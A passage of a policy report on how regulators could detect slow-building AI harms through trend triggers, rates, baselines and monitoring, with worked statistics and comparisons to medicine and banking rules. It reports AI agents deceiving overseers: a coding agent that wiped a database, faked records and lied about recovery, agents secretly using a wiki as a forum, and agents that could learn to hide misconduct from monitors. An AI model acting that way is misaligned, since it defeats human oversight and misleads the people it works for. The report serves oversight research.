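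The European Parliament may change the wording when it votes on the reform, which is due in December 2026 according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Article 88 shows that a legislature can write a duty to report trends into law, and the Commission still wanted that duty after reviewing how the wider regulation had worked. Neither fact shows that the article catches harmful trends in practice.

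### Medicines: the regulator looks for the pattern

In the EU, regulators as well as drug companies can check whether minor side effects form a pattern. Under the EU's medicines directive, companies must report serious suspected side effects to a central database within 15 days, and non-serious ones that occur in the EU within 90 days. The European Medicines Agency and national authorities then search the database for "signals", meaning information that suggests a new link between a medicine and a harm, or a new aspect of a known link.

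The database does not record how many people took each medicine, so analysts often compare shares of reports. Suppose it contains 1,000 reports about a new drug, and 30 of them (3%) mention liver injury. If 1% of the reports about all other drugs mention liver injury, the "proportional reporting ratio" is 3 divided by 1, or 3. One common screening rule selects a drug and reaction for review if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. A specialist then reads the reports to look for other explanations. For example, doctors may be giving the drug to people whose livers are already failing.

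This method compares a drug with other drugs rather than with its own past, although analysts can repeat it to see whether the ratio is rising. It works without sales figures, but it cannot show how common the injury is among users. It also depends on what doctors and patients choose to report, so publicity about a drug can sharply increase reports even though the drug is no more dangerous than before. If one widely used drug generates thousands of liver injury reports, the comparison share rises, which can hide the same problem in other drugs.

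Drug companies fill part of this gap with periodic safety update reports, which review a medicine's benefits and risks and must include sales data and an estimate of how many people have used it. Unless regulators set another timetable, a company files one every six months for the medicine's first two years on the market, when the normal rate of side effects is least certain. It then files annually for two years and every three years after that.

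A company must review the figures on its medicine whenever a periodic report is due, even if no numerical limit has been exceeded and no one has noticed a problem. If the balance of benefits and risks has worsened, regulators can change the conditions for using the medicine or withdraw it.

### DORA: adding related incidents together

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks and other financial firms report major computer incidents. Under a Commission regulation that supplements DORA, firms must also treat smaller, recurring incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, share the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Most firms have to check for this every month, but the smallest are exempt.

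In a hypothetical case, a software fault takes a bank's payment service offline three times in four months, for three hours each time. Each failure exceeds the two-hour limit on downtime for critical services, but a major incident of this type must pass at least two thresholds. The obvious second one is the number of customers affected, which under DORA must exceed either 100,000 or 10% of the bank's customers. Each failure affects a different group of 40,000 customers, which is below both limits. The bank would not have to report any of the failures on its own, but together they affect 120,000 customers, so it must report them as one major incident.

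If the failures had been five months apart, the bank would have had nothing to report, because no six-month period would have contained more than two of them and the largest total would have been 80,000 customers.

Under DORA, firms count events and add up their effects, whether or not failures are becoming more frequent. A bank with a steady failure rate could therefore still have to report its failures. Like other rules that group events, DORA would also miss a gradual loss of control that has not yet hurt anyone. Its great advantage over Article 88 is that the law sets the thresholds, so a firm cannot choose generous ones for itself.

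### Impact tolerances: a limit on harm

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks and insurers, requires each firm to identify its important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each one. An impact tolerance is the maximum tolerable disruption to the service. It must include a length of time and may include other measures, such as the number of customers affected. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

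The firm assumes that the service will fail and asks how long the failure could last before endangering the firm or the wider financial system. The limit does not depend on past performance, so a bank whose failures have grown longer every year cannot use that record to justify a longer limit. This makes a tolerance useful for ongoing conditions, even those that are not changing.

The firm's board approves the tolerances, so it might choose lenient ones, although supervisors can challenge them. A breach does not automatically trigger an incident report, but firms have a general duty to tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to be told.

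A time limit on each failure can still miss short failures that add up. If a bank's only tolerance were 24 hours per failure, its payment service could fail for one hour every day without a breach, and customers would lose 365 hours of service a year. To prevent this, the bank would need a second tolerance, such as a limit on total downtime in a month.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Counts events, tracks a rate or sets a limit? | Who sets the baseline or limit? | What brings the problem to the regulator? |
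|---|---|---|---|
| Article 88, medical devices | Tracks a rate, and severity, against a limit | The manufacturer | A significant increase over the documented level |
| Drug-safety signal detection | Tracks a rate, as a share of reports | Analysts at companies and authorities | The authority's own search, or a company's |
| Periodic safety reports on medicines | Tracks a rate; no numerical limit | The company estimates use; regulators assess the report | A date in the calendar |
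| DORA, recurring incidents | Counts events and adds up their effects | EU law | Related incidents that together pass the thresholds |
| Impact tolerances | Sets a limit | The firm, subject to supervision | Disruption beyond the limit, under a general duty of disclosure |

### An invented example: misconduct that grows by 5% a week

How well a trend trigger works depends heavily on its baseline. Suppose a company's AI agents commit an average of 20 minor acts of misconduct a week, such as opening a file they were told to leave alone. The average then grows by 5% a week, while the number of tasks stays the same. None of these acts does any harm, so an incident trigger never fires. A rule like DORA's would not fire either, because the combined harm is zero.

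A trend trigger needs a limit high enough that ordinary variation rarely exceeds it. If the acts occur independently, the weekly count follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. For an average of 20, that is about 4.5. A common choice is to put the limit three standard deviations above the baseline:

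20 + 3√20 ≈ 33

After n weeks of growth, the expected count is 20 × 1.05ⁿ. It passes the limit in week 11, when it reaches about 34.

Now suppose the company uses a rolling baseline instead, comparing each week with the average of the previous four. Those four weeks already include most of the growth, so the limit rises with the misconduct. At 5% growth, their average is always about 89% of the current expected count. The 11% gap does not exceed three standard deviations until the expected count reaches about 620, in week 71.

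| Week | Expected cases | Limit with a fixed baseline | Limit with a rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 33 | 33 |
| 11 | 34 | 33 | 47 |
| 30 | 86 | 33 | 103 |
| 50 | 229 | 33 | 246 |
| 71 | 639 | 33 | 638 |

By week 71 the agents are misbehaving 32 times as often as at the start and have committed about 13,000 acts of misconduct.

Real counts vary around the expected ones, so either rule may fire sooner. The fixed limit has about an even chance of firing by week 8. The rolling limit would probably fire at least once in the first 40 weeks because of an unusually bad week, but the next count would usually fall back below the limit, and staff could easily dismiss the alarm as chance. With the fixed baseline, the counts soon stay above the limit, so staff could not reasonably dismiss the alarm.

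The slower the growth, the worse a rolling baseline performs. If misconduct grew by only 1% a week, the expected count would pass the fixed limit in week 52 but take more than 12 years to pass the rolling one. A rolling baseline is good at detecting sudden jumps, which an incident trigger might catch anyway, but bad at detecting gradual failures.

A fixed baseline can go out of date. If the company gives its agents harder tasks or changes what it counts as misconduct, a comparison with last year means little. The company should be able to set a new baseline, provided it does so openly, states its reason and keeps the old series for comparison. Otherwise it could reset the baseline every few months, which would have much the same effect as a rolling baseline. Article 88 leaves some room for new baselines, since manufacturers keep their own documentation up to date.

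An absolute limit avoids the problem. If the company had set a limit of 50 cases a week in advance, the expected count would exceed it in week 19, regardless of the baseline.

### Why a count needs a denominator

The example assumed that the number of tasks stayed the same. Suppose instead that the agents perform one million tasks in week 0 and 5% more each week, and that they misbehave in 20 tasks per million throughout. The count would pass 33 in week 11, as before, although the agents were behaving no worse.

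A count can also miss a real rise in the rate of misconduct, which is the more dangerous mistake. If the company halved the number of tasks while the rate doubled, the count would stay at 20 and trigger no report. A trend trigger should therefore use cases per million tasks. A regulator would also want the count, since 600 acts of misconduct a week give more opportunities for serious harm than 20 do, even at the same rate.

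The choice of denominator can also mislead. If monitoring software checks only a tenth of the tasks, the company should divide by the number checked rather than by all tasks. If better software then finds twice as many cases, the rate will double even though the agents haven't changed. Drug regulators have the same difficulty when publicity increases reporting. One remedy is to run the old and new software side by side for a few weeks to measure how much of the increase comes from the software.

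### The price of a lower limit

A lower limit would catch the growth sooner but cause more false alarms. At two standard deviations above the baseline, the limit is about 29, and the expected count passes it in week 8 instead of week 11. If misconduct stayed at an average of 20, a limit of three standard deviations would cause a false alarm about once in seven years, while a limit of two standard deviations would cause almost two false alarms a year.

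A company that tracks more things gets more false alarms. If it watched 20 kinds of misconduct, each averaging 20 cases a week, it should expect about three false alarms a year with the higher limit and about 36 with the lower one. Staff who receive a false alarm every ten days will probably start to ignore the alarms. A regulator that received false alarms from every company would have the same problem as one that asked for reports of every minor incident.

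These figures are also optimistic because they depend on acts of misconduct being independent. Agents that share messages, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in, can learn the same trick on the same day. The counts would then vary more than the square-root rule predicts, causing more false alarms. A company can correct for this by measuring the variation in a stable period instead of relying on the rule.

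The company has better options than simply moving the limit. For example, it could use the lower limit but sound the alarm only when the count exceeds it two weeks in a row. In the invented case, this would detect the growth about a week later than the limit of three standard deviations usually does, but false alarms would come about once every 17 years instead of once every seven.

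## What trend-based rules have been proposed for AI, and would they work?

Researchers have proposed several ways to track AI harms that build up slowly, but few are complete trend triggers. A complete trigger must specify what to measure, who measures it, what result activates it and what must happen next. Most proposals are clearest about what to measure and give little detail about what must happen next.

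### Tolerance-based monitoring

Gomez and colleagues made the proposal closest to a legal trigger. They designed it for standing conditions such as distress among chatbot users, and want an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of such a harm to be reportable. By their account, no AI framework yet works this way. They would introduce the rule in three steps:

1. Regulators and companies agree on common categories of harm, so that figures from different companies measure the same thing.
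2. Developers measure each harm continuously. The figures they publish now come from occasional research projects.
3. The rules set tolerances and define which changes are reportable.

A rule could require a report when a rate spikes above its baseline, increases over a set period, or exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 of a chatbot's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. A jump to 14 in one week would be a spike, and a climb from 7 to 10 over a year would be a sustained increase. If the figure stayed at 7, only a fixed limit could make it reportable.

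The categories have to be agreed before tolerances are set, because otherwise each developer in effect chooses its own baseline and no outsider examines the choice. Gomez and colleagues cite the international banking rules known as Basel II, under which tolerances became workable only once banks had agreed on categories of loss and reported them consistently. They also warn that too few AI incidents have been recorded to give a reliable baseline, so developers would probably have to pool their data.

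The proposal doesn't specify how large a change must be to count or what a regulator should do with a report. It also concerns harm, which a gradual loss of control may not cause until late. But the same method would work for other quantities. For example, a developer could set a minimum for the share of agents' work that staff review, and report when the share fell below it.

### Warning levels for loss of control

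The Institute for Security and Technology borrowed its method from Cold War intelligence analysts, who watched for signs of an attack such as military build-ups. It lists seven indicators, or behaviours that could lead to a loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of a goal the developers did not intend, and drift in a model's behaviour. Documented evidence of one of these is an "indication". Analysts would combine the indications into a warning level:

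| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in products, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across products, two or more indicators together, or behaviour that has become more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
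| 5 | Controls fail, corrections do not work and harm occurs on a large scale |

Level 3 refers directly to change over time, which makes the scale more useful for detecting gradual failures than a list of reportable events. But the institute doesn't define words such as "isolated" and "widespread" numerically. The scale also doesn't adjust for how much agents are used, so the warning level could rise simply because companies used more of them.

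Level 4 is also ambiguous because it lists several signs without making clear whether one is enough. The coding agent that wiped a company's production database in 2025 also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage, and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. The institute connects this behaviour with deception, self-preservation and scheming. If any one sign is enough, AI reached Level 4 before the institute published the scale, but if all of them are required, no single case could meet the definition. The institute takes no position on the current level.

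None of the levels creates a legal duty. The institute wants companies and policymakers to use the scale to choose safeguards and agree on responses in advance. It acknowledges that by Level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in wide use. Legislators could turn the scale into a trigger by defining Level 3 as a certain number of indications per million tasks and requiring a report at that level.

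### Pooled reports from users

Thousands of similar bad conversations with a chatbot suggest a fault in the model, though any one of them may be a fluke. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting people who use an AI system, or are affected by it, report bad experiences to an administrator. The administrator pools the reports and acts when they show a pattern. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a government agency.

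Something like this happened informally in April 2025, after OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained on social media that the chatbot was encouraging people to stop taking medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. This worked because the problem was widespread and made good posts. A fault that affected a few people in private might never have attracted attention. Dai and colleagues know of no system for AI in mainstream use that meets their full definition.

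A related paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), gives a statistical test for whether a group makes up a much larger share of the reports than of the users. A high share might mean only that the group reports harm more readily, so the administrator has to assume a limit on how much more readily any group reports. Suppose that limit is 1.25 times the average user's rate of reporting the same harm. If a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, its true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

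They tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran the test after every new report and limited the chance of ever wrongly flagging any of 29 groups to 10%. One version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. This was probably before researchers identified the pattern. However, the people running the test already knew to look for myocarditis.

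This method compares groups of people rather than periods of time. If a harm doubled for every group, each group's share of the reports would stay the same, so the test would flag none of them. A regulator could get closer to a trend trigger by treating the users of each model version as a group. If a new version handled 20% of conversations but accounted for 50% of complaints, the regulator could see the change. The administrator would need to know how many people used each version, and usually only the developer knows that.

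Users also can't report problems that are hidden from them. Pooled reports might show that a chatbot has become more manipulative, but not that its developer's staff have stopped checking the code their AI agents write.

### Measuring how well a society could cope

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring society instead of the AI. It distinguishes a society's vulnerability (conditions that make it more susceptible to harm), its ability to cope with a shock, and its ability to adapt afterwards. An assessor might consider, for example, population health, emergency services and public policies. Resilience cannot be observed directly, so the assessor chooses measurable proxies for it.

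This is relevant to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many small disruptions leave a society too weak to survive a later shock. A government might count each year how many engineers could still restart the power grid if its software failed. But the framework is a planning aid, and no score requires anyone to act.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to individual companies that develop AI agents and applies it to one illustrative case. The adapted framework measures a company's contribution to resilience over time, which a regulator could compare from year to year. However, measuring that contribution would not establish whether the company was responsible for a decline.

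Some existing statistics also bear on gradual disempowerment. The most obvious is labour's share of national income, which Kulveit and colleagues cite. A fall in the American share from its usual 60% or so to 45% would be striking. But it would come late, could have causes other than AI, and wouldn't measure whether governments still listen to their citizens.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it measures | Who measures | What sets it off | What follows |
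|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance-based monitoring | Rate, severity or distribution of a harm | Developers, ideally with pooled data | A spike, a sustained increase or a crossed limit | A report; later action unspecified |
| Loss-of-control warning levels | Documented cases of seven behaviours | Analysts | A described pattern of cases, without numerical rates | Safeguards and planned responses, but no legal duty |
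| Pooled individual reports | Complaints about one system | The developer, a customer or an outside body | A pattern that the administrator defines | Investigation, a warning or withdrawal of a model |
| Societal capacity assessment | Vulnerability and the ability to cope and adapt | An assessor, using social indicators | Nothing automatic | Information for planning |

### Measures that mainly reveal more events

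Some reforms would give outsiders more information without creating a trend trigger. A duty to report near misses, for example, would lower the threshold for reporting individual events. A regulator could use the additional reports to calculate a trend if it knew how many near misses went unreported.

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the United States reach the FAA's reporting systems. If reports doubled, better reporting could explain only a small part of the increase, because reporting every collision would raise the total by only about 10%. Nobody has a comparable estimate for near misses with AI, so a doubling of reports might mean that agents had become more dangerous or that staff had become more willing to report.

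OpenAI created a voluntary system in September 2026, after independent researchers revealed that its agents had used a German-language website as a discussion forum. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour in future.

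OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. The framework sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. OpenAI released it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company is introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. The framework probably covers many events that SB 53 does not, but OpenAI reports them as individual cases. Readers cannot tell from six reports in six months whether misbehaviour is becoming more common, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish and the number of tasks its agents perform keeps changing.

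Evaluators who work inside AI companies have better access to that sort of figure. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An embedded evaluator could calculate the same rate every month and publish it, but neither arrangement appears to require this.

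None of these measures yet appears to produce rates that are published regularly. The evaluators would need the least additional setup to provide them, because they already work inside the companies and can publish what they find.

### Can news reports reveal a trend?

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news stories, so the number of entries depends on how often AI causes harm, how many people use it and what journalists choose to cover. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether such a database could still reveal a trend. They adapted a method from epidemiology that places each type of incident in one of six phases:

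- no evidence of any incidents;
- rare incidents;
- rapid growth without effective controls;
- persistently common incidents without effective controls ("endemic and unmitigated");
- persistent incidents that controls have reduced ("endemic and mitigated");
- incidents that are rare because controls work.

A formula assigns each month a phase based on the level of incidents and their recent direction. Abraham and colleagues suggest that regulators could require more reporting and closer supervision when a type of incident enters a worse phase. This would be a trend trigger if the formula assigned the phases correctly.

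Driverless cars offer an unusual chance to check, because companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and must report how far their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues applied the formula separately to these official records and to the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. The formula gave the same phase for both sources in only 15.3% of months.

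Two sources will sometimes agree by chance, as two people guessing at random would. Given how often each phase appeared in each source, chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7% of months. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

The kappa was 0.062, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the news-based phases gave almost no information about the phases in the official records. Shifting one series relative to the other by up to six months produced no statistically significant correlation, so late reporting does not explain the mismatch.

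Some of the disagreement was inevitable. The database contained no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while the state recorded at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could never match. In the other 39, the phases matched 13 times, when chance would have produced about eight matches. That is slightly better but still much too weak for a legal trigger. (The study's stated period, January 2019 to February 2025, contains 74 months rather than 85, but this is unlikely to change the result much.)

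The test covers one technology with only 75 recorded incidents in more than ten years, so news reports might work better for technologies with more incidents. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had 296 incidents but no official record to compare them with. They used the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough denominator. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, while the raw count did not surge until 2023. The result held when they varied their assumptions, so the calculation is stable, but it may not measure the true rate of harm.

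The phase labels also leave room for judgement. The six-phase formula classed deepfakes after March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues called them "unmitigated" because they saw no proof that outside intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level. The choice of label could determine whether a regulator acts, since it might investigate an unmitigated problem but leave a mitigated one alone.

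They conclude that experts should interpret the data, and show how by reading the driverless car reports themselves. They identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, and no independent panel attempted the same task. They also acknowledge that the changes they found were in how much the cars drove, not in how dangerous each mile was.

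### Separating harm from use

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimate harm and use separately, then compare how each has changed. If use and harm per use are both rising, they class the problem as "escalating". If use is rising but harm per use is falling, they class it as "mitigating". The other classes are "concentrating", in which fewer people face greater harm, and "receding".

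Their main example concerns American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that were harmful | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, while their share of all conversations fell by nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues therefore class the problem as "mitigating", though their model gives this classification only a 59% probability, with a 32% probability that the data support no classification. A trigger based on the total would have fired even though chatbots were becoming safer to use, while one based on the share would not have fired despite 1.6 million more harmful conversations.

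The AI Incident Database would have shown a very different trend. It contained two matching cases of harm in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025, mostly because two of the 2025 entries described problems that affected many people.

The estimates in the table depend heavily on OpenAI's October 2025 report that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply that percentage to every major chatbot throughout both years, so their estimated growth in conversations reflects only growth in users. If people became more likely to confide in chatbots during 2025, the estimate would not show it. They also tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify either, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and fail.

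### Objections to trend triggers

**There are no agreed measures.** A law that defined a measure too early could make a bad one permanent. But a regulator can compare a company with its own past before there is a shared measure for comparing it with competitors. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a constant bias tends to cancel out when an analyst uses the same method in both periods. If a company's software always misses half of its agents' misconduct, a doubling of misconduct will still appear as a doubling. The law could let each company choose its own measure at first, as EU device manufacturers do.

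**Outsiders can't calculate rates because developers hold the data.** This is true, but the data often exist. OpenAI's monitoring system reviews tens of millions of interactions by the coding agents the company uses internally, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. OpenAI also describes using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the chatbot's behaviour had upset the user. A company that can count both its agents' actions and the suspicious ones could report the rate of suspicious actions without handing over any conversations, and an embedded evaluator could check it. The objection is much stronger for models that people download and run themselves, because no company sees how they are used.

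A more serious problem is that developers would be under pressure to make the reported rate look good. Christiano's scenario of failed measures could occur on a small scale within a company's own safety reports. A developer might narrow its definition of misconduct or search less thoroughly. One remedy is to plant known cases of misconduct in the agents' logs and see how many the monitoring software finds. If a company reports 10 cases per million actions in both January and June, but the software found 80% of the planted cases in January and 40% in June, the true rate has probably doubled, from about 12.5 to 25 per million.

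Keeping the measure out of training also helps. If a developer trained its agents to avoid setting off the monitor, they might learn to hide their misconduct. OpenAI says that when it searches conversations, it uses users' mood only to find cases worth inspecting, not as a target. A regulator could similarly ask companies not to train their models or reward their staff to improve the reported figure.

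False alarms are unavoidable, but how much they matter depends on what an alarm requires. A few a year are tolerable if the company only has to explain the change within a month, but even one would be expensive if it stopped all development. The vaccine study also shows that stricter protection against false alarms delays detection. At the same setting, a version of the test with a looser guarantee against false alarms raised an alarm for young men after 34 reports, while one with a strict guarantee needed 69.

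Trend-based rules are hard to enforce. Proving in court that a company should have noticed a slow change is much harder than establishing when a break-in happened. The law can avoid this problem by requiring companies to submit, on fixed dates, the figures that would show such a change. A missed date is as easy to prove as a late incident report, and a regulator can detect false figures by checking them against the company's logs.

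A trend rule should penalise missing or false figures rather than the bad trend itself. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems manage both to help an industry learn and to hold companies to account, because the threat of a fine discourages honest reports. A company that expected a fine whenever misconduct rose would have good reason to stop looking for it. The regulator could still use its other powers to act on a dangerous trend.

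The last objection is that no single company is answerable for a trend across society. This is largely right, and measuring one company's contribution to resilience would not change it. A public statistics office is better placed to track trends such as falling wages. Developers could supply it with data that only they have, such as how many tasks their agents perform in each industry.

### What could regulators track now?

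The table gives the most practical measure for each pattern. "Now" means a company or public body could start collecting the figures with existing methods, even if nobody publishes them yet.

| Pattern | Possible measure | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review less of agents' work | Share of changes a person reads before they take effect; share of planted errors staff find | Yes |
| Agents break minor rules more often | Cases per million monitored actions, with planted cases as a check | Yes, within one company |
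| Users show signs of psychosis or mania | Share of weekly users | Yes, within one company, but it does not show the cause |
| Chatbots distort users' beliefs or decisions | Share of conversations that a fixed AI model rates as severe | Partly; the ratings are approximate |
| Models recognise safety tests | How often successive models write that they recognise the same tests | Partly; it gives only a minimum |
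| Small harms weaken society | Indicators of vulnerability and the ability to cope | Partly; nobody knows the critical level |
| Institutions stop needing people | Labour's share of national income | Partly; it is late and has other causes |
| Models hide abilities or seek influence | No reliable measure | No |
| Society pursues misleading measures | No reliable measure, because the usual figures would show improvement | No |

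The share of changes that staff review is the best candidate for a first trend trigger. The company already has most of the records, the denominator is just the number of changes its agents make, and the measurement does not depend on catching a model that is trying to deceive anyone. A fixed limit would be easy to state. The main weakness is that staff could approve changes without reading them properly, which planted errors can help detect. If staff reviewed 30% of changes two years in a row but found 45 of 50 planted errors in the first year and only 20 of 50 in the second, their control would have weakened even though the share had not changed.

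Rates of misconduct are nearly as practical, but they become less reliable as models get better at hiding it. Planted cases help only if they resemble real ones, and developers cannot plant forms of deception they have not thought of.
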